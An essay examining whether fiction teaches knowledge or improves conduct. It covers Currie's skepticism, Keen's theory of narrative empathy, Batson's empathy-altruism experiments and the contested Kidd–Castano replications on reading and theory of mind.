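Paloma Atencia-Linares, in *Book Symposium*, suspects that if novels teach us little, the conventions of fiction are to blame. She argues that imagination isn't the problem, since scientists and lawyers use it too. Currie replies that he did identify ways imagination leads us astray, particularly when we judge what would happen if something else happened first. But he accepts that it often gives us useful knowledge in simple cases where our surroundings help. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, can look at both, whereas a reader imagining a marriage in a novel has nothing similar to look at.

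### What a novel might teach about jealousy

Suppose a woman who has never been jealous reads *Swann in Love*, the part of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* in which Charles Swann, a rich socialite, falls for Odette. One night Odette sends him home early. Suspecting that she is expecting another man, he goes back, sees a light behind the shutters and knocks, but he has the wrong window. Later he reads one of her letters through its envelope and questions her about her past. Whatever he discovers gives him something new to investigate, and the reader concludes that checking on a lover makes jealousy grow.

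Currie distinguishes knowing facts, knowing what an experience is like, and knowing how to do something, and he accepts that fiction might provide any of them. The reader's conclusion about checking is a factual belief. She may also feel that she now knows what jealousy is like. If she has become quicker to notice jealousy in her friends, she may have gained a skill too.

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Someone who believes a horoscope may be right, but only by luck. Many philosophers say that knowledge has to come from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, illustrate this with *Bring Up the Bodies*, Hilary Mantel's novel about the fall of Anne Boleyn. A reader can reasonably learn from it that Boleyn was tried and executed for treason, because historical novelists conventionally keep to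 the known major events. Mantel also portrays Boleyn as malign. The historical record is unclear about her character, and novelists claim the right to speculate about motives, so a reader who believed this part could be right only by luck.

The belief about jealousy is more like the belief about Boleyn's character than the one about her execution, because no convention requires Proust to be accurate about how feelings develop. Currie can therefore accept that readers learn plenty of history and geography from novels, but that is not why Nussbaum and Booth value them.

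### The double standard

Currie says that people who claim some kind of fiction leads to error or bad behaviour are "rightly challenged to provide evidence for their claims", but that many books praising the improving powers of fiction do not offer evidence or even consider offering it. Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), who also reviewed *Imagining and Knowing*, quotes this passage and Currie's remark that we should be cautious about learning from fiction because "we want it to be true".

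The complaint is fair. Booth, for example, relied on what every engaged reader supposedly "knows" about the influence of books. Currie and his co-authors compare such testimony to pupils' assurances that they have learned French very well, which are worth something but don't replace exams.

This argument applies equally to facts, experiences and skills, but it shows only that cognitivists have not proved their case. In her review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Eileen John (2021) separates Currie's criticism of cognitivists' arguments from his bolder claims, including a doubt about how far fictions are "ever reliable sources" of improvement. She agrees with him on some points and strongly disagrees on others. Currie could be right that the philosophers lack evidence but wrong that there is little to find, so his bolder claims need separate support.

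Currie rejects the idea that we can ignore evidence about readers because the interesting question is what a novel has to teach, which we settle by interpreting it. For the purposes of conduct, he is clearly right. A brilliant essay on Proust could show that *Swann in Love* contains a theory of jealousy, but not that ordinary readers absorb the theory or that it is true.

Lamarque shares Currie's skepticism but has less confidence in psychological experiments. He mentions the worry that the constant call for evidence resembles Gradgrind's demand for measurable results, but defends Currie on the grounds that he asks for evidence only from people who say that the value of fiction lies in what it teaches. Lamarque would rather enjoy fiction for its own sake. That is a good reason to read novels, but anyone who falls back on it is no longer claiming that novels improve us.

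The philosopher Rafe McGregor (2020), in another review of *Imagining and Knowing*, complains that Currie never says what good evidence would look like. If fiction works slowly, a test straight after reading will miss most of the effect, while a test years later will also pick up the effects of everything else that has happened to the reader. McGregor concludes that researchers can accurately measure only insignificant effects.

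This dilemma is less severe than it looks. If researchers decide at random who reads which book, later events such as divorces and new jobs will on average affect both groups alike. These events make the results noisier without biasing them, and a larger study can overcome the noise. The main obstacle is that few people would agree to let researchers choose their novels for ten years.

### Testing what the novel suggests

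To test whether checking makes jealousy grow, a reader first has to make the claim more precise. It is almost certainly true that checking can make jealousy worse, and readers hardly need Proust to learn that. The claim that checking usually makes jealousy worse is more interesting and could be false, since a jealous person who finds nothing may calm down. Psychologists could ask several hundred couples to record each evening how jealous they had felt and whether they had looked through a partner's messages. A better test would also ask half of the couples, chosen at random, to stop looking for a month. If those couples became less jealous than the rest, the reader's belief would have some support. The novel can't provide that support, because Proust chose when Swann becomes more jealous.

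Currie argues that we can rely on scientific results without having to trust each scientist's integrity, because we trust the practices and institutions of science, such as experiment and peer review. By contrast, publishers and prize juries don't check a novel's psychology in this way, and readers seldom ask whether an experience in a story is much like the real one.

The literary scholar Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, disputes both sides of Currie's contrast between science and fiction. He says Currie makes science sound too safe. Scientists aim at bold, imaginative discoveries, which often overturn what had seemed secure and may later be overturned themselves. He also says fiction has its own tests, because audiences have highly developed intuitions about people, critics have expertise, and storytellers correct one another, as Joyce challenges Homer.

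Boyd is right about how scientists get their ideas, but scientists then test those ideas against results they don't control. *Swann in Love* resembles a bold idea that no one has tested yet. Novels therefore have some value as a source of hypotheses, and a psychologist might well get the idea for the study of couples from Proust. But reading a novel does not justify believing the hypothesis it suggests.

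The tests Boyd describes probably remove gross errors. A novel in which people felt jealous of strangers' shoes would puzzle its readers unless the author explained why. But an audience can't catch a mistake that it shares with the author, and audiences want other things besides truth. Gilmore recalls Aristotle's advice to prefer a convincing impossibility to an unconvincing possibility in a plot. Currie writes, in a passage Lamarque quotes, that the audience for narrative art "is simply not tuned to the issue of truthfulness".

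According to Lamarque, critics don't help much either. If one novel's theme is that hope springs eternal and another's is that hopelessness prevails, critics ask how well each work develops its theme, and don't consult psychologists to find out which is true. Currie finds this view of criticism implausible as a whole, because he thinks truth contributes to literary value, but he concedes that literary practice does not take truth seriously. Rival storytellers don't settle which account is true either. In *Othello*, another man provokes the jealousy with lies and a stolen handkerchief, and it quickly turns murderous. Swann's jealousy develops more slowly and is largely his own doing. Perhaps each account fits some people, but we can't learn how many by comparing the two works.

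Some cognitivists reply that novels, like thought experiments in philosophy, can give reasons without reporting real events. Currie and his co-authors take this reply seriously. We often imagine how a plan might fail so that we can change it in time, and the film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows how American controls on nuclear bombers might fail. An expert can check that scenario against the real procedures, which the film apparently got wrong, but nobody has anything similar to check a novel's portrayal of jealousy against.

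Currie adds that a good thought experiment is short and isolates one problem. A novel has subplots, surprises and a distinctive style, and may make an outlook attractive just by giving it to a likeable character. James's late prose could leave readers too busy following the sentences to ask whether anyone would behave like Maggie Verver. The evidence on this last point is mixed. Currie and his co-authors cite research in which difficult style made no significant difference to what readers believed.

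### The wise author

Readers could still trust Proust's account of jealousy if they had good reason to think he understood it unusually well. We often rely on experts whose work we cannot check. But Currie thinks we have reason to be suspicious of the "wise author" who understands human motives better than other people do.

In his 2011 article, Currie gave two grounds for this suspicion, and the psychologist Keith Oatley summarises them in OnFiction's *Is fiction misconceived* (2011). The first is that novelists rely on folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining actions by beliefs and desires, while laboratory work has shown that people are often wrong about why they act. Currie's example was an experiment in which people who held a hot cup of coffee judged others to have warmer personalities. The second is a 1994 study in which the psychiatrist Felix Post diagnosed 291 famous men from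 their biographies and found severe psychopathology in 48 per cent of the writers, a higher share than among the scientists, statesmen, thinkers, artists or composers. Currie inferred that writers might be worse than other people at judging the emotional impact of imagined events.

Psychologists who repeated the coffee experiment with more people did not find the effect, so evidence like this is no longer a reason to trust laboratory findings over *Middlemarch*. There is better evidence that people misjudge their own motives, and Oatley accepts that they do, but he replies that folk psychology still works much of the time. He argues that Currie could not have arranged to write his article if people's stated intentions had nothing to do with their actions.

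Oatley also objects that Currie did not compare writers with the general population, in which a later study found that about half had suffered an anxiety disorder at some time. The two figures measure different things, because Post was counting severe cases and diagnosing dead men from books. But Oatley is right that the inference from illness to poor insight is weak. Post put Proust among the severe cases, but a man who has suffered badly from jealousy may describe it better than a calm man, even if he is too quick to assume that everyone's jealousy is like his.

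Currie's 2020 argument about expertise is more convincing than the argument about illness. A weather forecaster finds out when he is wrong, but a novelist, like the reader who misjudges Maggie Verver, does not, even if he watches people closely all his life. Proust may still have had insight, but his skill as a novelist is poor evidence of it, so the reader needs some other reason to trust him.

Oatley also denies that novelists are telling readers what to believe. On his view, a story is a simulation in which we imagine ourselves in a situation and notice how we feel. This makes the author's opinions less important, but accuracy still matters, because readers would learn the wrong things from an inaccurate story, just as a pilot would from a badly built flight simulator.

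### Feeling that one has learned

A woman who reads Proust may feel sure she knows what jealousy is like, but Currie asks how she could tell. If she becomes jealous ten years later and thinks "this is just how I imagined it", he argues that she may have imagined it correctly by accident, and that she may misremember what she imagined.

McGregor's sensible answer is to let people who have had the experience judge the book. If many jealous people say that Proust has got it right, a reader who has never been jealous has some reason to trust his description. But the jealous readers draw on their own memories, and she has no memories of jealousy, so the same words might produce something quite different in her. Their approval doesn't show that she has understood the description correctly.

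A narrator can simply tell readers what a character feels, and Currie also worries that this "easily won certainty about mental events" gives them unrealistic confidence in their ability to understand real people. The worry applies best to novels with an all-knowing narrator, and less to *The Golden Bowl*, where James makes the reader guess what the characters feel.

Currie distrusts tests of such skills when psychologists give them immediately after people read a short story. In *Why is everyone so annoyed with me?* (2013) he compares them to experiments in which people did better at trivia after imagining a professor, or walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. Nobody would take the slower walking as evidence of a lasting physical change. These experiments, like the coffee experiment, failed in later replications, so they are unfortunate examples. His objection about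 timing still holds, because an improvement that fades within an hour doesn't show that readers have acquired a skill.

Currie tentatively suggests that so many readers feel sure they have learned from fiction because they are pretending to learn. While reading, we pretend to learn about Swann and Odette. He thinks the pretence may extend to learning about love and jealousy in general, and that we slip in and out of it without noticing. On this account, readers who say a novel taught them something are sincere, but they have mistaken pretending to learn for learning.

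Kjeldgaard-Christiansen calls this the weakest argument in the book. These readers sincerely believe that they have learned, and he cannot find any fact about them that would make it a pretence. He also points out that people can really learn something while pretending. For example, an actor who takes fencing lessons to play Hamlet learns to fence.

Gilmore accepts for the sake of argument that readers only pretend to learn from fiction, and draws two consequences. The first is worse for fiction than Currie suggests, because someone who wrongly believes that a medicine works is worse off than someone who doesn't know whether it does. The second is that if readers only pretend to learn from good novels, perhaps they also only pretend to pick up false beliefs and vile attitudes from bad ones, in which case people needn't worry about harmful fiction.

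Currie and his co-authors cite evidence that counts against this comforting thought. In a 1999 study by Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig, readers who thought a story was fiction were more likely to accept false claims in it, such as that mental illness is contagious, than readers who thought it was true. If those readers changed their minds, fiction does more than set up a pretence of learning. That would weaken Currie's explanation but support his main argument, because a process that leads people to false beliefs this easily is unreliable.

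### Whether the belief came from the book

Even if checking does feed jealousy and the reader now believes it, she may have believed it before she read Proust. Landy's readers of Chaucer found the moral they already held. To rule this out, researchers could ask a few hundred people about jealousy, assign them at random to *Swann in Love* or another novel of similar length, and ask them again a week and a year later. A third group could read one page stating that checking feeds jealousy. If that group changed its mind as much as the Proust readers did, the story would have added nothing to the statement.

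Observing people who already read Proust would not be enough to show that fiction improves conduct, since people choose their own books. Currie raised this worry in 2013 with the example of an "intelligent, socially attuned and generous friend who reads Proust," who may have had those qualities before reading him (quoted in the Washington Independent Review of Books' *Does Reading Literature Make Us Better?*).

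The philosopher Elisabeth Schellekens Dammann, in *Book Symposium*, thinks that researchers who test a single novel are looking for the wrong thing. On her account, we learn from the accumulated effect of many works, and a lifetime of Tolstoy or Austen gives a reader "the scaffolding necessary for seeing the world differently". Asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* is like asking what she learned in 1998. What we learn is mixed up with what we already knew, so a reader who has been to Japan will get something different from *The Tale of Genji*. It also depends on what the reader does with the book afterwards.

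Currie agrees that any effect is likely to depend on a lot of reading, but he does not think this makes it impossible to study. Researchers can't measure the harm done by one cigarette, but they know something about the harm of smoking between one and four a day. He also doubts that the effects must add up. Regular meals sustain us without making us healthier every year, and reading might work the same way. If a single short story measurably raised empathy, and the gains accumulated, people who had read thousands of stories would have impossibly high levels of empathy.

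Currie makes a similar reply about mixed causes. Medical researchers can separate the effect of age on Covid-19 from the effect of the illnesses that come with age. In principle, researchers could also separate the effect of books from the effect of experience, but Currie doubts that anyone will pay for the research, and to that extent he concedes Schellekens Dammann's point.

Currie distinguishes what we learn *from* a book from what we learn *by reading* it. He owns a textbook on computability theory that he can't follow. Trying to read it taught him how little talent he has for the subject, but nobody would credit the textbook with that lesson. If Swann's behaviour makes a reader notice how often he goes through his wife's phone, the reader has learned something true and useful by reading Proust. Currie leaves open whether the novel deserves the credit, and thinks the case for literature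 depends heavily on the answer. The answer hardly matters for conduct, because the wife is better off either way if her husband stops going through her phone.

Schellekens Dammann also says that we cannot "get it right" about this scaffolding as we can about the American Civil War, and that the proper standard is whether we keep putting our insight to its best use. This concedes too much, because a believer in astrology also makes new connections and sees the world differently. Unless something distinguishes scaffolding that helps us understand people from scaffolding that misleads us, we have no good reason to call it knowledge.

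### Empathy

Currie's last main argument addresses the claim that fiction makes us more empathic. He finds the evidence mixed and lists several reasons the benefit may not appear. One is moral self-licensing, in which people who have just done or felt something good treat it as permission to behave worse. A reader who has cried over a fictional refugee might feel she has done her share and ignore the next appeal to help real refugees. Currie considers this a genuine barrier. But psychologists have had trouble reproducing some of the best-known licensing effects, and laboratory results on self-licensing are only indirect evidence about the effects of reading novels.

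Currie also argues that empathy does not always help moral reflection or lead to good results, so a reader who became more empathetic might not act any better. This objection applies to only one supposed benefit of fiction. A reader could learn from Proust that checking on a lover makes jealousy worse, and use that knowledge well, without feeling anything for Swann.

### Currie's position in 2024

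*Learning from Fiction*, which Currie wrote with five philosophers and psychologists, is milder in tone than his earlier work. He and his co-authors call it implausible that no one ever learned anything from a work of fiction, and direct their skepticism at "easy-going optimism" about the right kind of novel. They also warn against too strict a standard for learning. A person who goes from believing that the earth is flat to believing that it is a sphere has improved her beliefs, even though the earth is not exactly a sphere. If *Swann in Love* moves a reader from a bad theory of jealousy to a less bad one, that should count as learning.

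In the same volume, Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard go further, writing that for now it is more reasonable to conclude that fictions do not affect beliefs at all.

In a 2024 interview with the philosopher Anna Ichino, *Conversation with Greg Currie*, Currie said he had "never claimed categorically" that great literature cannot teach us about minds and motives. That fits poorly with his 2011 article, where, as Oatley quotes him, he denied that the classics leave their readers with "more knowledge, clarified emotions, or deeper human sympathies". By 2013 he was more careful, claiming only that there was surprisingly little evidence of such benefits. By 2024 he and his colleagues had found a small positive relationship between reading fiction and cognitive benefits in a large reanalysis of experiments and surveys, though few of the studies had looked for harm. He told Ichino that the effects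 might be short-lived and the link with lifetime reading merely a correlation, but that the case for fiction would have looked very bleak without these findings.

*Learning from Fiction* also describes a benefit to which most of Currie's objections do not apply. Nobody needs the film *The Third Man* to learn that we should not support our friends when they do evil things, but a vivid story can remind us of what we know and are tempted to ignore. Currie and his co-authors suggest that such reminders are valuable because they connect belief more effectively to action. A jealous man may have known for years that he shouldn't read his wife's messages, but stop only after reading Proust's account of Swann's jealousy. He needs no new knowledge to stop, so it does not matter whether Proust is a reliable source. But the reminder must change what he does, and Currie and his co-authors give no evidence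 that such reminders usually succeed.

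## Whether empathy for characters leads to action: Keen's case

Suzanne Keen, a literary scholar, accepts that readers feel empathy for characters, but asks whether this leads them to help anyone in real life. She set out her theory in a 2006 essay, "A Theory of Narrative Empathy", and developed it in *Empathy and the Novel* (2007). She reprinted the essay in *Theories of Narrative Empathy* (2022) and corrected some of her earlier views there.

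### Feeling with a character

In her handbook entry *Narrative Empathy* (2013), Keen defines the term as the sharing of feeling and perspective that people experience when they read, watch, hear or imagine a story about someone else's situation. The definition covers affective and cognitive empathy, but her argument about action mostly concerns shared feeling.

Keen separates narrative empathy from sympathy and from personal distress. A reader who empathises with a character in pain feels some of that pain. One who sympathises feels pity, a response close to compassion that psychologists often call empathic concern. A reader in personal distress also catches the character's pain, but focuses on his own discomfort and wants it to stop. He might find the scene of the mother folding her drowned son's shirts so upsetting that he shuts the book.

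Psychologists associate sympathy with helping and personal distress with avoidance. Keen describes empathy as a precursor of sympathy but says sympathy may not follow. A novel could therefore make readers share a mother's grief without making them want to help bereaved people. In *Empathy's neglected cousin*, the literary scholar Howard Sklar argues that sympathy for characters deserves study in its own right. On conduct, he is probably right, because wanting to help someone is closer to helping than sharing their feelings is.

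### Which books and which readers

Critics have credited many techniques with producing narrative empathy, including first-person narration, passages that follow a character's thoughts, vivid settings, length, and unusual language that slows the reader down. Keen warns that the same technique can have different effects. In *Le roman peut-il nous rendre meilleurs ?*, the reviewer Jean-Baptiste Mathieu (2007) is convinced by her argument that psychological research is far from confirming these critics' claims. Researchers have mostly studied films and short stories, because a novel takes too long to read in a laboratory.

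One later study shows how hard it is to measure even the feeling of empathy. Lauren Fowler and Sally Bishop Shigley recorded the facial muscle activity, skin conductance and self-reports of students preparing for health care careers as they responded to *W;t*, Margaret Edson's play about a professor dying of cancer. Savvas (2017), in *Rethinking Empathy Through Literature*, calls the results inconclusive and adds that students responded far more strongly to the film of the play than to the text. If that holds generally, people who want to spread empathy have some reason to prefer films to books.

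Keen writes that she shares Jane Eyre's feelings though she is not an orphan, and that readers can feel with a rabbit. She suggests that readers may spontaneously share a character's feelings and identify with the character as a result, whereas people usually suppose that identification comes first. If the usual view is right, a teacher could widen students' empathy by assigning novels about people very unlike them. But if empathy comes first, readers bring it to a book rather than getting it from the book, and Currie's generous friend who reads Proust would have been generous and empathetic from the start. This would weaken the educational claim without refuting it, because a disposition might still grow with use.

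Keen lists twenty-seven such hypotheses, most of which nobody had tested. She also separates a novel's literary quality from its power to produce empathy. This is a problem for Nussbaum, who relies on Henry James, because a reader may feel more for the heroine of a poorly written romance than for James's Maggie Verver.

### What Keen concludes, and from what evidence

Keen's conclusion is more cautious than people sometimes suppose. In 2006 she wrote that the links between novel reading, narrative empathy and altruism had "not yet been proven to exist". In *Empathy and the Novel* she finds the case for altruistic consequences inconclusive. In her handbook entry she states the book's position slightly more strongly, writing that narrative empathy "does not often lead to documented altruistic action". This does not rule out that empathy for characters sometimes leads to action. There may be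 few documented cases because few people have looked for them.

Keen reached this conclusion by reviewing existing work in psychology, philosophy and literary history, along with readers' and authors' accounts of their own experience. She did not run an experiment on whether readers go on to help others. Such a review can show that nobody has established the effect, but it can't show that the effect is absent or how large it is. Keen is closer to West and Currie than to Posner in this respect.

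Keen also gives reasons not to trust the belief just because it is popular. In her preface, which Mathieu quotes, she writes that it would be comforting if novel reading, empathy and altruism were linked. She grew more suspicious because cultural authorities were stressing the link just as reading became a minority pastime. Novelists express the belief so often that she thinks they may be its source. They have an obvious interest in it, though that doesn't make it false.

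Keen's historical examples include a complaint by Coleridge, who in the 1790s described a lady weeping over the sorrows of Goethe's Werther while drinking tea sweetened with human blood, by which he meant sugar grown by slaves. Coleridge invented the lady for a polemic against the slave trade, so the example shows only that someone could weep over a novel and be indifferent to real suffering. Not all real readers of the time were like her. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 people in Britain gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s, and some of them must have read novels. But the campaign that persuaded them relied on pamphlets and asked for a practical step they could take in daily life.

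### From people in need to characters

Defenders of fiction often take their account of how empathy leads to action from the social psychologist C. Daniel Batson. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathic concern for someone in need makes us want to help for that person's sake. The rival explanation is that we help to relieve our own discomfort, in which case people who can easily walk away should often do so.

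Miho Toi and Batson tested this in 1982. They played 84 students a recorded interview with Carol Marcy, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident, and then asked them to help her catch up on her lectures. They told some students to imagine how Carol felt and others to concentrate on the information. They also told some that Carol would soon be back in their class, where they would see her, and others that she would study at home. Among students who had concentrated on the information, 76 per cent offered help if they expected to see Carol, but only 33 per cent if they did not. Among students who had imagined her feelings, the figures were 81 and 71 per cent. Being able to avoid Carol made much less difference to them, as Batson's hypothesis predicts.

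Other psychologists have disputed whether the motive in such experiments is really altruistic. This matters little for conduct, because Carol gets her lecture notes either way. (Helping one person may also be unfair to others, as Batson found in a 1995 experiment.)

For a novel to produce help by this route, four things have to happen:

1. The novel makes people feel with a character.
2. The shared feeling turns into concern for the character.
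3. The concern extends to real people in a similar position.
4. Readers who are concerned about real people help them.

Toi and Batson's result supports the claim that people help those they are concerned about, but it does not show that empathizing with an invented character produces concern for anyone real. The students were in a sense responding to fiction, since the researchers had made Carol up, but they believed she existed, were asked to help her, and could do so by giving up some of their time. A reader of *Jane Eyre* knows Jane does not exist, receives no request, and cannot help her.

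Keen objects that some commentators assume Batson's hypothesis applies to fiction. According to the publisher's description of the 2010 paperback of her book, the hypothesis is valid for empathy with real people, but nobody has demonstrated it for empathy that comes from reading fiction. This is a good objection to people who cite Batson as if he had studied novels. It would no longer hold if experiments found that people help more after reading a story they know is fictional.

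### Characters who ask for nothing

Keen also argues that fiction may produce strong empathy for the same reason that it produces little action. In a 2022 afterword, which Miller reprints in *The Art and Science of Empathy*, Keen suggests that readers share characters' feelings so readily partly because they don't have to do anything in return. Readers feel safe because a character "can't turn around and ask for help".

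Research on real appeals gives Keen some support. In 1994 Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd let students choose which of two appeals for a homeless man they would hear, an emotional one or a more factual one. Students who expected to be asked for a lot of help more often avoided the emotional appeal. If people avoid empathy when it might lead them to make a sacrifice, they can feel it safely when reading a novel. Nussbaum considers it an advantage that a reader has no stake in Maggie Verver's marriage. On Keen's argument, the same safety means that readers practice feeling but never learn to give up an evening or a week's wages.

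Keen's argument does not depend on whether readers' emotions are real or reasonable, because a reader who weeps for Jane Eyre has nobody to help either way. Philosophers have debated these emotions since Colin Radford pointed out that three claims conflict: we feel for characters, we feel only for people we believe to exist, and we don't believe that characters exist. *Emotion in Fiction*, a survey of the debate, reports that Radford thought our feelings for characters incoherent.

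Keen's later work weakens the argument. Audience members often told her that memoirs and biographies moved them as much as novels did, and she came to accept that life writing also invites empathy. If readers feel as much for real people as for invented ones, freedom from obligation cannot fully explain why novels move us. But the subject of a biography is often dead, and even a living memoirist rarely asks the reader for anything, so life writing may leave readers nearly as free of obligation as novels do.

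A more serious objection is that readers are expected to help real people in the character's position, not the character, and an author can ask on those people's behalf. Stowe did so in the last chapter of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, where she addresses the reader directly. She asks Northern churches to take in and educate people who have escaped from slavery. She also asks what any individual can do, and answers that "they can see to it that they feel right". Keen's argument suggests that most novels lack a request like the appeal to the churches, which connects the reader's feeling to a real need. The advice to feel right would have worried Keen, because it lets a reader who has wept over Eliza think that she has already done her part.

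### Stopping and misreading

Keen also writes that when a story distresses people too much, they put the book down, walk out of the theatre or turn off the screen. She at first excluded personal distress from her theory for this reason, but in a 2018 chapter she decided this was a mistake. She now treats distress as a real empathic response and connects it with the debate about trigger warnings. If she is right, a horrifying account of a famine may lose the readers who feel most, and a gentler account may keep them but mislead them about how bad famine is. However, a reader who can't finish a chapter about a starving child may still send money.

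Readers who finish a book may empathise in ways the author did not intend, which Keen calls empathic inaccuracy. A reader of *The Golden Bowl* who feels mainly for the adulterers may be an example. Keen was once somewhat dismissive of these responses. In a later article, described in a Hamilton College news item, she tries to explain them without judging the author or the reader. She also thinks such responses can be useful, because people who disagree about whom to feel for have something to discuss.

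Misunderstanding a real person can do direct harm, unlike misunderstanding a character. Keen finds a warning in Michael Ondaatje's novel *Anil's Ghost*, in which a forensic expert born in Sri Lanka returns during the civil war to identify skeletons for the United Nations. On Keen's reading, the novel shows how an outsider who relies on empathy may simplify, misunderstand and cause harm without meaning to. Petraschka and Werner (2024), in *Empathy’s Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art*, mention a related doubt, that we empathise most easily with people like ourselves, so empathy helps us least where we need it most. A reader who has cried over one novel about refugees may feel so sure she knows what the refugee family in her street wants that she never asks them.

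### Whom authors want to reach

Novelists often try to direct their readers' empathy, and Keen calls this strategic empathy. She divides it by audience:

- Bounded strategic empathy addresses members of the author's own group.
- Ambassadorial strategic empathy addresses people who are distant in time, place or culture.
- Broadcast strategic empathy addresses everyone, through experiences that all people can recognise.

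The same book can do all of these. Myriam Chancy's novel *What Storm, What Thunder* (2021) follows ten people before, during and after Haiti's 2010 earthquake. A Haitian survivor may recognise her own street and the people she lost. A reader in Ohio may learn for the first time what the disaster was like. Readers anywhere can share a parent's fear for a child. Chancy told Miller that she did not want there to be "only one way into a story like this".

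The good that empathy can do depends on which readers an author reaches. Ambassadorial empathy comes closest to what Nussbaum hopes for, since authors use it to ask readers to care about people they would otherwise ignore. Bounded empathy may comfort or unite a group, but it can also strengthen the group's hostility to others. Keen accepts that authors can use empathy for ideological manipulation.

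Thomas Dixon's novel *The Clansman* (1905) encourages white readers to empathise with white Southerners and presents the Ku Klux Klan as their rescuers. D. W. Griffith adapted it as the film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), and the economist Desmond Ang has found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county. Fear and hatred of black people probably contributed more to this violence than empathy with white characters did, but the case is still evidence against any general claim that stories don't affect behaviour. It also fits Keen's point about requests, because organisers revived the Klan the same year, so viewers who wanted to act on the film soon had a group to join.

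### Small kindnesses, slow changes and teachers

The literary scholar Patrick Colm Hogan complains that Keen demands "moral heroism" from readers. Keen answers that she took this standard from Nussbaum, the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman and others who made large claims for empathy. That is a fair reply to those writers, but it does not answer a more modest version of Hogan's complaint. Suppose a woman reads a novel about dementia and becomes more patient with her father on the telephone. Her conduct has improved, but nobody will document it, so we can learn very little about kindness on this scale from Keen's remark about documented altruism.

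Empathy for characters may also change readers' attitudes before it changes their actions. Keen grants this when she discusses Oprah Winfrey's television book club. By praising empathy as a response to fiction, she says, Winfrey may encourage a large audience to try harder to see other people's point of view, and so change their dispositions if not their actions. Such changes can matter, since someone who comes to feel differently about refugees may vote differently. But an attitude can go years without affecting conduct, as it did for the ethics professors who condemned eating meat and ate it anyway. Keen also reports the critic Harold Bloom's less hopeful view that people who enjoy feeling with characters will mostly look for more books to read.

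If the changes are slow, researchers need to follow readers for a long time. Keen asked for long-term studies that compare different groups of readers, and Savvas reads an essay Keen published seven years after her book as mainly a call for more evidence. Some historians and psychologists look for the effect over centuries instead. Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined, and considers the spread of novel reading as one possible cause of humanitarian reform. Keen points out that even Pinker does not claim that rising empathy simply caused the decline. Nobody can isolate the effect of novels over such a long period, because there are too many other causes, including richer economies and stronger states.

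Keen herself came to favour the reply that readers need other people. In 2007 she already thought it important to follow reading with discussion or teaching. Later she told Miller that the good effects people associate with stories come largely from empathy between people, and that students need "a person in the mix to guide and inspire them". In her 2022 afterword to a book about teaching climate change through literature, she says that the books "won't do it alone". She praises teachers who teach factual accounts alongside the novels, ask students to take on roles, or encourage them to attend to nature when they write haiku.

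This fits her argument about characters, because a teacher can make the request for help that a character cannot. For example, a teacher could ask a class that has read a novel about a flood to go and fill sandbags. But it is also open to Posner's objection that any improvement is due to the teacher. The objection matters to a school deciding whether to spend six weeks on a novel, even if it doesn't matter to the people helped, so Keen's later view needs the same kind of evidence she asked Nussbaum for. A school could give two classes the same teacher, discussions and invitation to volunteer, assign a novel to one and newspaper reports to the other, and count how many students from each turned up.

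## What experiments on reading and behaviour have found

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments of the kind Currie asked for, but hardly any measure conduct, such as whether readers go on to help anyone. In a typical experiment, some people read a short story while others read an article or nothing. A few minutes later, everyone takes a test of how well they recognise emotions or answers questions about how sympathetic they are.

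### Recognising what others feel

The best-known experiments are by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano, psychologists at the New School for Social Research in New York. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013) reported five experiments on whether reading makes people better at working out what others think and feel. Kidd and Castano expected literary fiction to exercise this ability because its characters are complicated and often behave unexpectedly, while popular fiction relies more on plot. They had no clear way to measure how literary a story is, so they used work by canonical or prizewinning writers as their literary texts.

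In their first experiment, Kidd and Castano randomly assigned 86 people to read a short piece of either literary fiction or nonfiction. The readers then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a set of 36 photographs of people's eyes. For each photograph, they chose one of four words for what the person was feeling, such as "irritated", "comforting", "bored" or "playful". The readers of literary fiction scored higher. In four more experiments, Kidd and Castano compared literary with popular fiction, and the readers of literary fiction again did better. According to CultureCase (2014), a website that summarises research on the arts, the largest of these had 356 participants.

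Newspapers reported the result widely, and other psychologists soon tried to repeat it. Maria Eugenia Panero and her colleagues combined data from three research groups, covering 792 participants who had read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. They found that literary fiction gave no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. A team member told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016) that reading fiction did not improve theory of mind "in the half an hour in which we are testing our participants".

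Kidd and Castano replied that the Panero team had failed to assign participants properly at random and had included people who had not really read the texts or had skipped a test of their reading habits. When Kidd and Castano excluded the participants they objected to, people who had read literary fiction scored significantly higher than those who had read popular fiction. Panero and her colleagues answered in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

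A Dutch replication shows how much a result can depend on whom the researchers exclude. In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind* (2018), Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated the largest of the original experiments with the same six stories. Among the 393 participants left after exclusions, those who read literary fiction scored 1.46 points higher on the eyes test than those who read popular fiction, slightly more than the 1.25-point difference in the original. But the team had already analysed the same data for a Dutch journal and found no effect.

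The main difference between the two analyses was a rule about reading speed. In the later analysis, the team followed Kidd and Castano and removed people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. For the earlier one, in the Dutch journal, they had removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page. Pages had about 1,200 words, so nobody could have read one that quickly. Van Kuijk and her colleagues recognise that the stricter rule is more sensible. It also leaves fewer participants, which makes a real effect harder to detect. But if the advantage came from reading the stories, it is odd that it disappears when people who skipped pages are removed.

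Another weakness of the Dutch experiment is that it did not assign participants to stories strictly at random. The researchers posted the six stories as separate online tasks with the same description, and participants picked one. The popular stories were also longer on average, and more of the people who started them may have given up or skimmed.

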